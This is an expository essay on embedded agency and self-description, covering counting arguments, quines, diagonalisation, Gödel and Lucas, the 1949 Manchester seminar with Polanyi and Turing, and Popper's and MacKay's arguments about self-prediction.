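# Embedded agency and whether a knower can be described from outside the system it belongs to

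## What it means to describe a knower from inside or outside its world

An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it models and acts on, as people and robots are. Much of the theory of rational action deals instead with a dualistic agent, which is separate from its environment and exchanges signals with it only through fixed input and output channels, much as someone playing chess by post affects the game only through letters. Embedded agency is the study of what changes when the agent is no longer separate. The main difficulty, which predates the term, is that a knower that belongs to the world has to represent itself along with everything else.

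Suppose a warehouse owner sends a robot round a building to make a complete plan of it. The robot can easily record the walls and shelves. But the robot is also in the building and keeps the plan in its memory, so a complete plan has to include both the robot and the plan itself. When the robot adds the contents of its memory to the plan, it changes that memory, and the plan is immediately out of date. A technician can avoid this problem by copying the robot's whole memory onto a laptop with a larger disk. Her copy stays correct for as long as she keeps the robot switched off.

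It is tempting to conclude from cases like this that nobody can fully describe a knower. That runs together three questions:

- Can an insider hold a complete model of a world that contains it?
- Can an outsider completely describe a knower?
- Could the knower use such a description if the outsider handed it over?

The robot's trouble with its plan concerns only what an insider can hold. The technician's disk suggests that an outsider can do better, at least for the robot's physical state. However, the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in his from-to account of knowing that someone observing a knower's workings misses what those workings mean to the knower.

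Whether the knower could use the description is a separate question. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in the United States, gives an example. A surveyor wants to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, but the builders will see her map and build the road so as to prove it wrong. Any map she shows them will therefore be false, though she might well draw a correct one if she kept it hidden from them. So a true outside description can exist even if its subjects cannot receive it without making it false.

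### Counting states

The simplest argument that an agent can't fully model a world it belongs to is about size. MIRI points out that an embedded agent modeling its environment in every detail would also have to model itself in every detail, and that self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent.

For example, an agent with 10 bits of memory has 2^10 = 1,024 possible memory states. If its world consists of 20 bits, including those 10, the world has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible states. However the agent uses its memory, each memory state must stand for 1,024 world states on average, and the agent cannot tell apart world states that share a memory state.

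*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) puts the same limit in more general terms by treating the agent as an automaton, a simple rule-following machine, inside a larger computation. Its finite number of internal states limits its capacity, so there are patterns of input and output that it cannot produce. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) applies the point to the universe. A computer that simulates the universe "from within" has to represent all of the universe's roughly 10^78 to 10^82 particles, but is itself made of only some of them. A simulation "from without", on a computer whose state is decoupled from the universe, does not have that problem.

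The counting argument is sound, but it proves less than people often think. First, it only establishes an average. The agent could reserve one memory state for exactly one world state and let the other 1,023 memory states share the remaining 1,048,575 world states, 1,025 each. If the world is in that one state, the agent's memory identifies the state of the entire world, including the memory itself. Second, the argument assumes that every combination of bits is possible, which need not be true. If the laws of this world force the 10 outer bits to match the 10 bits of memory, only 1,024 world states can occur, and every memory state identifies one of them completely.

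In both cases, somebody has to know the code. The 10 bits don't specify which world each pattern stands for, so an agent could carry a complete description of its world without being able to read it.

The counting argument shows that an agent cannot distinguish every state a larger world might be in. The agent could still have a short description of that world if the world happens to be regular. MIRI grants that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions, but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

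### Royce's map of England

Unlike a short, rule-like description, the robot's plan was supposed to correspond to the building piece by piece. The American philosopher Josiah Royce worked out the consequences of this kind of description in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, a supplementary essay to his Gifford Lectures of 1899. As John Maraldo explains, Royce was answering a challenge he found in the philosopher F. H. Bradley, for whom every attempt to relate the One and the Many seemed to produce an endless series of further relations.

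Royce imagines that someone levels a patch of English ground and draws on it a perfect map of England, correct down to every marking on the surface. The map is itself one of those markings, so it must contain a picture of itself, that picture must contain another, and so on without limit. An observer who found a map with no further map inside it would know that the map-maker had failed.

A real series of maps within maps would soon end. England is about 600 kilometres from end to end. If each map is a thousandth of the length of what it shows, the first is 600 metres long, the second 60 centimetres and the third 0.6 millimetres. The fifth is only a few atoms across, too small to contain a sixth. The perfect map therefore requires ground that can be divided for ever, as Royce said, and he admitted that no one could build it. He was interested in the logical point that one finite instruction,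 "map England exactly, in England", implies the whole endless series.

Royce took the general principle from the mathematician Richard Dedekind, who defined an infinite system as one whose elements can be matched one to one with those of a proper part of itself. By the same counting argument as before, this is impossible in a world with finitely many parts, so a map that is only part of such a world cannot match the whole item for item.

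### How a program prints its own text

Although computer programs are finite, some print their own complete text. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the logician W. V. Quine. A quine takes no input, so it cannot read its own file.

The obvious way to write one leads straight into Royce's regress. A program that prints a text has to contain the text in quotation marks; but then the text it should print includes those quotation marks and what is inside them, which calls for a longer quotation, and so on. The way out is to use one piece of text twice. This is a complete quine in the programming language Python:

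`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

It works in these steps:

1. The program stores a template under the name `s`. The template is the text of the program with a gap, `%r`, where the template itself belongs.
2. The last instruction, `print(s % s)`, takes the template and fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template.
3. The double sign `%%` turns into a single `%`, and the program prints the result, which is the line above, character for character.

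The program uses the template once as instructions for laying out the line and once as text to copy. Because the program can produce the quoted copy when needed, the template does not have to contain a copy of itself, and the regress never starts. The mathematician John von Neumann used the same trick for self-reproducing machines. In his design, as *From Idea to Reality* describes it, one unit reads a tape as building instructions, another copies the tape without interpreting it, and the new machine receives the copy.

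Quines are a special case of the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. The theorem states that for any mechanical procedure that rewrites programs, some program does the same thing after the rewriting as it did before. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), Kleene's proof in essence constructs a self-reproducing program. *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) concludes that, in practice, one may write a program as if it already had access to its own full text.

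Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, derives the quine, a program that prints its own description. All programs are numbered, and a rewriting procedure turns program number *y* into one that prints *y* whatever its input. By Kleene's theorem, some program, number *n*, behaves exactly like its rewritten version, so it prints *n*, which is its own description. Theorists of embedded agents routinely rely on this kind of self-reference, as when Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, let the code of an agent and the code of its universe refer to each other.

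### One's program and one's state

A finite program can contain a full description of itself even though a finite system can't match a part of itself, because the two results concern different things. A quine reproduces its program, which stays the same while it runs, but not its state, which is everything in its memory at a given moment, including any unfinished work.

If 4 of the 10 bits in the earlier agent hold its program, a copy of those 4 fits easily into the other 6. A copy of all 10 does not fit into 9, because 9 bits have only 512 states and can single out at most half of the agent's 1,024. No code gives every state a shorter description, although some states have one, such as "all zeros". The warehouse robot also faces the problem of timing, because writing down its state changes that state, although it can write down its program without changing the program.

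It also matters where the description comes from. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* credits von Neumann with a distinction between "passive" and "active" self-description. In the passive case, an outside agent supplies the description, and a finite system can hold it as a proper part of itself and use it to simulate itself. In the active case, the system tries to obtain the description by inspecting itself. In general it cannot, because inspection can disturb the state being inspected, and no general method exists for inferring a rule from the behaviour it produces. Some knowers could therefore use a description of themselves supplied from outside but could never have found it alone. This is the reverse of the road-builders' case, and it is a good reason to treat finding a description and using it as separate problems.

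### Diagonal arguments and fixed points

An agent can have the text of its own program and still not know what it will do. The standard proof is a diagonal argument, which builds an object that differs from each item on a list in at least one place. Suppose there are four programs that each answer yes or no when given the text of a program.

| | Text of A | Text of B | Text of C | Text of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
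| Program A | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Program B | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| Program C | no | yes | **no** | yes |
| Program D | no | no | yes | **no** |
| Diagonal, reversed | no | no | yes | yes |

The bottom row reverses each entry in bold. It differs from A's row in the first column, from B's in the second, and so on, so it cannot be any of the four rows. The same method would produce a missing row for a longer list, even an infinite one. More memory weakens the counting argument, which depends on size, but does not affect the diagonal argument.

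Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, follows the mathematician F. William Lawvere in showing that results by Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Turing share this pattern. If *f(p, q)* is the answer program *p* gives to the text of *q*, and *α* swaps yes and no, then the new row is *g(q) = α(f(q, q))*. If *g* were the row of some program *t*, then *f(t, t)* would have to equal *α(f(t, t))*, which is impossible because *α* changes every answer.

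A fixed point of a function is a value that the function returns unchanged. The function that swaps yes and no has no fixed point, which is why the diagonal argument works. If the answer is instead a probability *p* of yes, and the swap turns *p* into 1 − *p*, then one half is a fixed point and the contradiction disappears. Royce's map has a fixed point too. He noted that the maps within maps shrink toward a single point. That point on the map lies exactly on the spot in England that it represents. Kleene's theorem guarantees another kind of fixed point, a program that behaves the same before and after the rewriting.

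Turing's halting problem shows how self-description and unpredictability are connected. Suppose someone had a program H that could always determine correctly whether a given program would eventually stop. By Kleene's theorem, a programmer could write a second program that produces its own text, runs H on it, and then does the opposite of what H predicts. It loops forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops otherwise. H is wrong about that program, so no such H exists. The second program needs a complete description of itself to run H on itself. Svozil therefore concludes that a system capable of universal computation can contain a complete theory of itself and still, in general, be unable to predict some of its own behaviour.

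### Priors and realizability

Most real agents know neither their own source code nor the laws of their world, so they have to learn. In the usual mathematical account, the learner is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis it considers, and revises these probabilities by Bayes' law, P(h|e) = P(e|h) · P(h) / P(e), where *h* is a hypothesis and *e* is the evidence. If a robot considers a corridor equally likely to be blocked or clear, and then gets a sensor reading four times as likely in a blocked corridor as in a clear one, its probability for "blocked" rises from 50 to 80 per cent. No evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero.

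Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses an agent considers, with some positive prior. An agent can still predict tolerably well without it. As MIRI explains, a Bayesian's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis it considers by no more than a fixed amount, which depends on that hypothesis's prior. If the prior is 1 in 1,024, the amount is 10 bits, however long the run. But other things can go badly wrong. For example, the agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads a third of the time or two thirds of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them, so the agent will drift forever between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

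Realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses an agent considers, is hard for an embedded agent to meet because a complete and detailed hypothesis about the world would have to include the agent itself. It is harder still when the world contains other agents. Game theorists use the term "grain of truth" for a positive prior probability on the true environment, including the other agents in it. Assuming that every agent has one can lead to contradiction, because each agent's behaviour depends on what it expects the others to do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a learner that considers every environment that a program can at least approximate in a certain way. The learner itself is outside that class, so if its world may contain a second learner of the same kind, the true environment may be missing from its hypotheses, and the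 guarantees that depend on realizability no longer apply.

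## Polanyi, Newman and Turing on whether a machine can represent the mind, 1949 to 1961

On 27 October 1949 the philosophy department of the University of Manchester held a seminar on the mind and the computing machine. Michael Polanyi, who had moved from chemistry to social studies the year before, had prepared a statement that used results in logic by Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski to argue that no machine could represent the mind. Two of the mathematicians present, Alan Turing and Max Newman, knew this area of logic very well. Turing had given a mathematical definition of a computing machine in 1936, and Newman had taught him the foundations of mathematics at Cambridge. The philosopher Dorothy Emmet organised the meeting, and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the physiologist J. Z. Young also spoke.

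An unnamed member of the department took notes, which Jack Copeland edited as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. The notes are a rough draft and reduce most speeches to a line or two. Polanyi's statement survives in full. Blum (2010) printed it in *Michael Polanyi* with a reader's handwritten comments, and thinks the handwriting could be Turing's.

### What Gödel and Tarski proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences, all so explicit that a machine could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as later improved by J. Barkley Rosser, applies to any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. Every such system has a sentence that it can neither prove nor disprove.

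Gödel gave each formula and each proof a code number, so that a sentence about numbers can also be about proofs. With the same double use of a text that makes a quine work, he built a sentence, G, which states that G has no proof in the system. The core of the argument is short:

1. Suppose the system proves G. The system can check that proof, so it also proves that G has a proof, which contradicts G. The system is then inconsistent.
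2. So if the system is consistent, G has no proof in it.
3. That is exactly what G states. So if the system is consistent, G is true.

The system can carry out these three steps itself, so it proves the whole sentence "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which step 2 rules out. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

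Tarski showed that if a language can express arithmetic, no formula in it picks out exactly its true sentences. Such a language can refer to its own sentences through code numbers, so a formula for truth could be used to construct a sentence meaning "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not. A richer language, called a metalanguage, can define truth for the first language, though not for itself. The language of arithmetic can, however, express "provable in this system". Truth and provability therefore cannot coincide, and a system that proves only truths cannot prove all of them.

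### Polanyi's statement and the replies to it

Polanyi assumed that a computing machine can do exactly what a formalised procedure can do. He pointed out that when we think about how Gödel's proof works, we feel compelled to accept the unprovable sentence G as true. We can add G to the axioms, find the new system's own unprovable sentence, accept that too, and continue indefinitely. He concluded that only a mind can find new truths this way, because the process cannot be formalised. He read Tarski in the same way, arguing that people can always reflect on the truth of what they have just said, although nobody can ask within a formal language whether its sentences are true.

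The annotator disagreed with both points. Beside the first, they wrote that we cannot formalise the procedure in the same language but "we can formalize the meta-language". Beside the claim that our minds are not limited as formal languages are, they wrote: "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes." This seems right, because anyone can say "this sentence is not true" in English, and reflecting on that sentence doesn't remove the contradiction.

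Newman, who replied first at the seminar, said that the sentences outside the system come from a definite rule, so a machine can produce them. A programmer could write a loop that takes a list of axioms, constructs G for that list, adds G to it and starts again. The endless procedure Polanyi described is such a loop. Newman thought it more interesting to ask whether a machine could have written Gödel's original paper, and he expected experiment to settle that. Sieg (2006) gives a partial answer in *On mind & Turing's machines*, reporting that a program found Gödel's proofs automatically, but only after its makers had supplied several of the main steps as axioms, including the one that produces self-referring sentences.

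Polanyi replied to Newman that the "semantic function", the work of giving symbols their meaning, lies outside the formal system. When the discussion returned to this near the end of the evening, Turing said that someone adding up figures on a blackboard follows a method of addition, perhaps consciously, while her nerve cells follow rules of their own without her awareness. Polanyi took him to be suggesting that one could eventually specify the semantic function too, and objected that a machine is fully specifiable while a mind is not. Turing answered that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that it would be impossible to find the programme inside even quite a simple machine.

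Turing's example shows that an observer may fail to find the rules a thing follows even though the rules exist and its maker could write them down. Polanyi replied with a different point, that any specification of a mind depends on something the specification leaves out. The minutes record no argument for this claim.

### Repeating the step outwards

Turing had studied Polanyi's endless procedure more closely than anyone else in the room. In his doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), he asked how much of mathematics one could prove by repeatedly moving outwards from a system. According to Blum, Polanyi later wrote in *Personal Knowledge* that this work foreshadowed what Turing said at the seminar.

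The simplest version starts with ordinary arithmetic, T₀. The next theory, T₁, adds the axiom that T₀ is consistent, T₂ adds the axiom that T₁ is consistent, and so on. Each theory proves something that the one before it could not. T_ω combines the axioms of all these theories, where ω is the first ordinal, or counting position, after all the whole numbers. T_ω+1 then adds the axiom that T_ω is consistent, and the series continues.

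To write down "T_ω is consistent", someone has to describe infinitely many axioms in a finite way, in effect by giving a program that lists the stages. Many different programs would do, and the choice turns out to matter a great deal. Turing proved that for any true statement of the form "every number passes such-and-such a calculation", some description of stage ω+1 yields a theory that proves it. Welch, in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, explains that there is a trick to this. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes:

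1. Write a program that lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and checks one more even number before each stage.
2. If the program ever finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes, it switches to a theory that has its own consistency among its axioms. By Gödel's second theorem, such a theory is inconsistent.
3. Arithmetic can therefore prove that if Goldbach's conjecture is false, the pooled theory is inconsistent.
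4. The next stage adds the axiom that the pooled theory is consistent, and Goldbach's conjecture follows at once.

If the conjecture is false, the program does not describe stage ω, and the resulting theory proves the conjecture only because it is inconsistent and so proves everything. To know that the program describes stage ω, you would already have to know that the conjecture is true. Turing saw this and wrote that the completeness theorem "as usual is of no value". About twenty years later, Solomon Feferman used a stronger principle than consistency and found routes through the ordinals along which every truth of arithmetic becomes provable. Other routes miss some truths, and Welch notes that finding a route that misses none is no easier than recognising a single correct description.

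Newman and Polanyi were therefore each partly right. A machine can take the outward step and repeat it, as Newman said. However, any one program for repeating the step produces one list of axioms, and that list has an unprovable sentence of its own. Going further takes a new description of the stages, and no program can recognise all and only the good descriptions. Turing called the judgement required here "intuition", and he wanted a logic that would show exactly where a proof relied on it. He wrote that intuitive judgements are often correct, but "by no means invariably" so. The thesis shows that a machine would need something extra at these points, but leaves open whether people have it.

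### Lucas and the view from outside the system

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that people do have it. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, which he read as a paper in 1959 and published in 1961, set out an argument much like the first part of Polanyi's statement:

1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. We can write these down as rules and axioms, so every machine corresponds to a formal system.
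2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it cannot produce as true.
3. We, "standing outside the system", can see that G is true.
4. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas replied to Newman that someone can add a "Gödelizing operator" to the machine, but the result is a different machine, with a new G that it cannot produce. Turing had also objected, in 1950, that beating one machine in this way is a "petty triumph", since nobody beats all machines at once. Lucas replied that he does not need to, because the mechanist claims that some particular machine can do everything a mind can do, and so has to name one and stick with it. Lucas then has to find only one thing that machine cannot do, however trivial, which is enough to answer Newman and Turing.

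The standard objection is to step 3. Gödel's argument shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that much about itself. Suppose a mechanist gives Lucas a program of a hundred million lines and tells him that it reproduces his mathematical judgement. Lucas can work out the program's G and prove that G is true if the program is consistent, but the program can prove this too. To do better, Lucas has to know that nothing in those hundred million lines ever leads to a contradiction, and he can't know that just from being outside the program.

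Lucas discussed two forms of this objection. The logician Hartley Rogers argued that Gödel's theorem cannot refute mechanism unless people can assert their own consistency while remaining consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem does not apply. Lucas replied that our contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions, and that we withdraw them when we notice them. He added that sane people won't assert just anything, whereas an inconsistent system can prove any statement. He therefore thought a mind could reasonably affirm its own consistency on informal grounds.

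But a person can resolve to remove contradictions without knowing that none remain. Lucas himself mentioned naive set theory, which was deeply rooted in ordinary ways of thinking and turned out to be inconsistent. He also seems to apply a double standard, since he lets the mind rely on informal grounds for its consistency but requires the machine to derive everything from its rules. A machine can also take the outside position. T₁ has the consistency of T₀ among its axioms, so it proves the G of T₀, and a machine running T₁ is as much outside T₀ as Lucas is.

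In a 1951 lecture, which Sieg analyses, Gödel concluded more carefully that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human mind could ever solve. He believed the first, because he shared the mathematician David Hilbert's conviction that people can solve every well-posed problem of this kind. The incompleteness theorems do not establish that conviction, and without it they do not rule out that each of us is a machine whose consistency we cannot prove.

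### Polanyi's argument from the use of symbols

Polanyi had another argument, which does not depend on anyone's ability to see that G is true. It grew out of his remark to Newman about the semantic function. He developed it in "The Hypothesis of Cybernetics", a three-page comment that recycles the ideas of the 1949 statement, as Mullins (2023), in *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"*, points out. He then expanded it in a lecture in Chicago in 1954 and in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). The fullest early version is in the lecture. Polanyi, in *Rules of Rightness*, argues in roughly these steps:

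1. Taken by itself, a formal system is a set of marks with rules for writing more marks.
2. It works as a system of deduction only for someone who can identify the marks and knows how to use them, who understands the axioms as asserting something, and who accepts the proofs as demonstrating something.
3. The system does not contain these acts. They are its "unformalized supplements".
4. We can formalise some of them, but the larger system that results again works only for someone who identifies, understands and accepts.
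5. So no formal system contains everything that its own use depends on.
6. A machine carries out a formal system. So no machine can represent the mind that uses it.

Step 4 starts a regress that Polanyi had already described in 1949, using a passage from Kant. If you need a rule to tell you whether a case falls under a rule, you need another rule to tell you how to apply that one. His practical example was the law. Reformers in France and Switzerland tried to bind judges to a strict reading of the legal codes, but a body of interpretation inevitably grew up around the codes. Polanyi thought formalising was useful for replacing large informal judgements with smaller and more obvious ones, but he found the hope of removing them all absurd. He compared it to the policy of a Hungarian transport minister who heard that the last carriage of a train sways, and ordered the railways to detach the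 last carriage from every train.

Newman's reply does not answer this argument, because someone still has to understand and accept the additional sentences his loop produces. The consistency objection does not apply either, because Polanyi makes no claim here about which sentences people can prove. The first five steps seem to me a sound description of what it takes to use a formal system.

The sixth goes further than the regress supports. The regress shows that nobody can get understanding by adding more rules that someone then has to understand, but it leaves open whether understanding can consist of a mechanism that runs without consulting any rules. Turing's blackboard example suggests that nerve cells work this way. A sorting machine that reads handwritten postcodes also identifies marks, in some sense, without needing a second rulebook to explain the first.

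Polanyi would say that identifying a mark means identifying it correctly, and that the machine does so only by the standards of the people who rely on it. In a passage of *Personal Knowledge* that Blum quotes, Polanyi argued that something counts as a machine only to a person who uses it to achieve something. That is plausible for sorting machines and calculators, but it makes use by a person part of the definition of "machine", so it cannot settle whether a physical mechanism could have standards of its own. Lucas also protected his conclusion by restricting what counts as a machine. He wrote that if a very complicated construction did answer its Gödel question correctly, it would no longer be a machine for the purposes of the discussion.

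### The observed and the observing mind

Polanyi also applied the argument to people who study other people. He said that using a calculator involves a mind, a machine, and whatever the mind uses the machine to think about. A second person could take the machine's place. If a psychologist discovered a mechanism that completely accounted for how her subject solves a certain type of problem, she could use him to solve such problems, much as she would use a calculator. To do so, she would have to understand what the mechanism means and judge that her account of it is correct, but her picture of him would include neither ability. In "The Hypothesis of Cybernetics", Polanyi called a machine "an interpretation of an observed mind and not of an observing mind".

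Polanyi allowed that this inequality is often harmless. A physiologist recording someone's reflexes rightly claims powers of judgement that the reflexes lack, and a psychiatrist watching an epileptic seizure is in much the same position. But he thought the inequality becomes inconsistent when two people meet as equals, because each must then credit the other with the powers he claims for himself. He held that we know this "responsible core" of another person only by conversing with them, and that no model built from measurable variables can include it.

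The psychologist can't coherently treat her own judgement as mere mechanism that understands nothing while she relies on it to decide that her theory is true. But a colleague could study her, and a third person could study the colleague, and the argument doesn't identify a physical fact about any of them that an observer must miss. It does show that an outside description of a knower needs someone who can read it. The 10-bit agent carried a complete code for its world but couldn't read it, so it lacked what Polanyi calls the semantic function. A psychologist with a complete wiring diagram of her subject would still have to supply that function herself.

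Polanyi needed to say what the unformalised acts consist of to support his stronger claim that the diagram leaves out something about the subject. In 1949 he had told Turing only that these acts existed. He began to describe them in his Gifford Lectures of 1952, where he first distinguished subsidiary from focal awareness.

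## Predictions that reach the person predicted, from 1950

Polanyi thought that a psychologist's complete diagram of her subject would leave something out. Two of his contemporaries asked what would happen if the subject got hold of the diagram. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a machine cannot fully predict itself. Ten years later Donald MacKay, a Scottish physicist turned brain researcher, made a related argument about a person who reads a forecast of her own decision, and in 1974 he commented on Polanyi's account of tacit knowing. Both men allowed for the sake of argument that the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the state of the world at one moment fixes everything that happens later.

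### Popper's predicting machines

Popper was attacking the belief that science could in principle predict every event to any desired precision. The usual illustration is Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that knows the position and speed of every particle and calculates the rest of history. Popper replaced the demon with a calculating machine, which he called a predictor. As Takács describes it in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, the predictor knows every law of nature and can do any relevant calculation, but it is a physical object inside the system it has to predict. Popper claimed that there are prediction tasks no such machine can perform, and in particular that no predictor can fully predict its own future states.

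Part of the difficulty is time. Suppose that at 10:00 a predictor starts working out what state it will be in at 11:00. Its own calculation is part of what will happen inside it during that hour, so it has to predict the calculation too. If it can do this only by going through the steps one at a time, it won't have the answer before 11:00. A faster processor doesn't help, because a faster machine also has more steps to predict.

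A machine can avoid this obstacle whenever there is a shortcut. For example, a machine programmed to wipe its memory and switch off at 10:30 can correctly print at 10:05, "at 11:00 I shall be off, with a blank memory". The time lag therefore rules out self-prediction by step-by-step simulation, but not every correct self-prediction.

The other part is logical, and Popper took it from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A much simpler example is a predictor that must answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" Both answers are wrong, because yes means that it will answer no, and no means that it won't. Being faster would not help the predictor. But a second machine that has studied the first can easily predict which wrong answer it will give.

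Popper thought that a machine unable to predict itself would also have trouble predicting whatever it interacted with. Fink reconstructs the reasoning in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*. A machine that can't foresee its own states can't foresee how it will disturb other things, so it has to keep the disturbance too small to matter. It can't do that if the other thing is a predictor studying it in turn, because predictors have to amplify faint signals from whatever they study. Only a machine that stayed outside the "society of predictors" could predict its members.

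Fink doubts the claim about self-prediction on which all this depends. He thinks Popper pictured a series of provisional predictions, each correcting for the effects of the last, and assumed the series could never finish. But in classical physics a disturbance obeys the same laws as everything else, so a predictor might be able to solve directly for a prediction that already allows for its own effects. Fink offers this only as a fallible intuition, and it is right in some cases and wrong in others.

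Popper concluded that even the world of classical physics is indeterministic. This follows only if determinism means that someone inside the world could predict everything in it. But a world can have a single possible future even if none of its inhabitants can work it out.

### MacKay's secret forecast

MacKay came to the problem through a thought experiment he presented in about 1952 to the Ratio Club, a London discussion group to which Turing also belonged. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, quotes his recollection. MacKay had imagined being able to look at any part of his own brain, and noticed that he could never see certain states of his visual system, because seeing them would change them. Someone else could still describe those states to him in words. But words would not help with the part of the brain that stores beliefs,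 because he would have to store the description there.

MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, brings out the difference with an example about breathing. Suppose a scientist writes down a woman's breathing rate and means to show her the note. She breathes 14 times a minute, but he works out that the excitement of reading the note will raise this to 16. He writes 16, and the note is correct when she reads it. MacKay thought that nobody could make this kind of allowance for a description of her beliefs. His argument, which he set out more fully the same year in the journal *Mind*, runs as follows:

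1. Suppose that her brain is deterministic, and that any change in what she believes involves a change in her brain.
2. An onlooker secretly obtains a complete description of the part of her brain that holds her beliefs. He works out from it that she will choose tea. The description is of a brain that has not taken in the description.
3. If she read it and believed it, her brain would no longer match it. She would be wrong to believe it, and the forecast would lose its basis.
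4. The onlooker keeps it to himself, so he is right to believe it.
5. The forecast therefore has a claim on his unconditional assent but none on hers.

MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, explains that by "unconditional assent" he meant assent to which a person's theory and data logically commit her. Anyone who accepts celestial mechanics and the astronomers' observations, for example, has to accept the date of the next eclipse. He later gave a double test, under which anyone who believed the forecast would have to be correct and anyone who disbelieved it would have to be mistaken. The eclipse forecast passes this test for everybody, but the forecast of tea fails it for the woman it is about, and MacKay concluded that her choice is "logically indeterminate" for her until she makes it. He denied that she is merely ignorant, because she would not be right to accept any description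 of her present beliefs.

The philosopher C. J. F. Williams replied within months. Ruth can't accept the sentence "Ruth is mistaken in thinking that it is raining" while she still thinks it is raining, but if it is true, it is true for everyone, including her. Williams thought the forecast of tea was likewise a truth that one particular person cannot express. MacKay answered by reserving "true" for what anybody would be right to believe, and called the onlooker's forecast "valid" for onlookers instead. His answer changes the label but doesn't show that the onlooker is wrong about anything.

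The woman can believe the forecast without reading it. Norman (2004), in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*, compares this to signing a blank cheque, because she trusts that whatever the sealed envelope contains is correct. In 1971, replying to the philosopher John Watkins, MacKay agreed that she has no reason to deny that distant observers hold a correct forecast of her choice. So the argument limits what an insider can be told about herself, but does not make the outside description any less accurate.

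MacKay also considered an onlooker who could allow for the effect of her reading the forecast. He accepted that a forecast could be true if she believed it, but said she would not be mistaken to disbelieve it, because her disbelief would make it false. In 1978 the philosopher William Hasker challenged him with a forecast that also predicted she would believe it. MacKay gave the same answer, and Hasker objected that no forecast could then meet MacKay's standard.

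Hasker's complaint is fair. If the forecast is correct, the person it describes will believe it, and in a deterministic world the case in which she disbelieves it will not arise. In Coghill's example, someone with a scan of his brain could tell him before a hotel breakfast that he will have the full English without beans, and he would believe it because he never has beans with a full English. MacKay's double test identifies a real difference between breakfasts and eclipses, since our beliefs can affect what we have for breakfast, but it doesn't show that what we will have is still open.

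His case is stronger for a complete description of her beliefs than for a forecast of one choice. The memory limits that stop a finite system from holding a copy of its own state also apply to the complete description, but a forecast such as "You will choose tea" takes up very little memory.

### Whether MacKay confused two kinds of necessity

Coghill accepts most of MacKay's answers to his critics but accuses him of a mistake that none of them had raised, the modal fallacy. Logicians write □ for "necessarily", and read it as "in every possible situation". Let B stand for the woman's brain state and A for her choosing tea. The sentence "if she is in state B, then necessarily she chooses tea" can mean either of two things:

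- □(B → A): in every possible situation, if she is in state B, she chooses tea.
- B → □A: if she is in state B, then she chooses tea in every possible situation, including those in which she is never in state B.

Determinism supports only □(B → A). Inferring B → □A from this is like arguing that because bachelors are necessarily unmarried, no bachelor could ever have married.

MacKay often called the choice inevitable for the onlooker but not for the woman. Coghill objects that only the conditional, □(B → A), is inevitable, and that the woman has as much reason to accept it as the onlooker has. She can agree that a brain in state B leads to tea, even if she can't correctly believe that her own brain is in state B now. Nobody has to accept the unconditional claim that she necessarily chooses tea, □A.

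This is a good criticism of the word "inevitable", but MacKay's argument doesn't need it. In the 1970 paper he explained that unconditional assent is the assent one owes to a conclusion after accepting its premisses, and that one doesn't owe such assent to the premisses themselves. The onlooker accepts □(B → A) and B, so he has to accept A. The woman can accept □(B → A), but she can't correctly accept B, so nothing commits her to A. They differ only over B, and neither of them needs □A.

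Coghill's own repair distinguishes two situations. In the first, only the onlooker knows the description, B holds, and A follows for everyone. In the second, someone has told the woman the description, so her brain is not in state B. We can deduce nothing about A from □(B → A) and "not B". Coghill infers that both tea and not-tea are possible here, which would make her future open even though physics is deterministic.

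The inference does not work. Once she has read the description, her brain is in some other state, B′, and if physics is deterministic, B′ leads to one definite choice just as B did. We can't deduce that choice if we know only that her brain is not in state B. Another onlooker who watched her read the note could find B′ and predict what she would do next.

### Agents that defy any forecast

After MacKay's talk, an audience member, Major C. W. Hume, raised a difficult case. A physiologist calculates that if he tells a man he will choose porridge, the man will choose prunes just to be contrary. So the physiologist writes down "prunes" as his real forecast and tells the man "porridge". MacKay replied that the physiologist could not claim that the man ought to believe what he was told. If the physiologist told him the real forecast instead, it would no longer be reliable.

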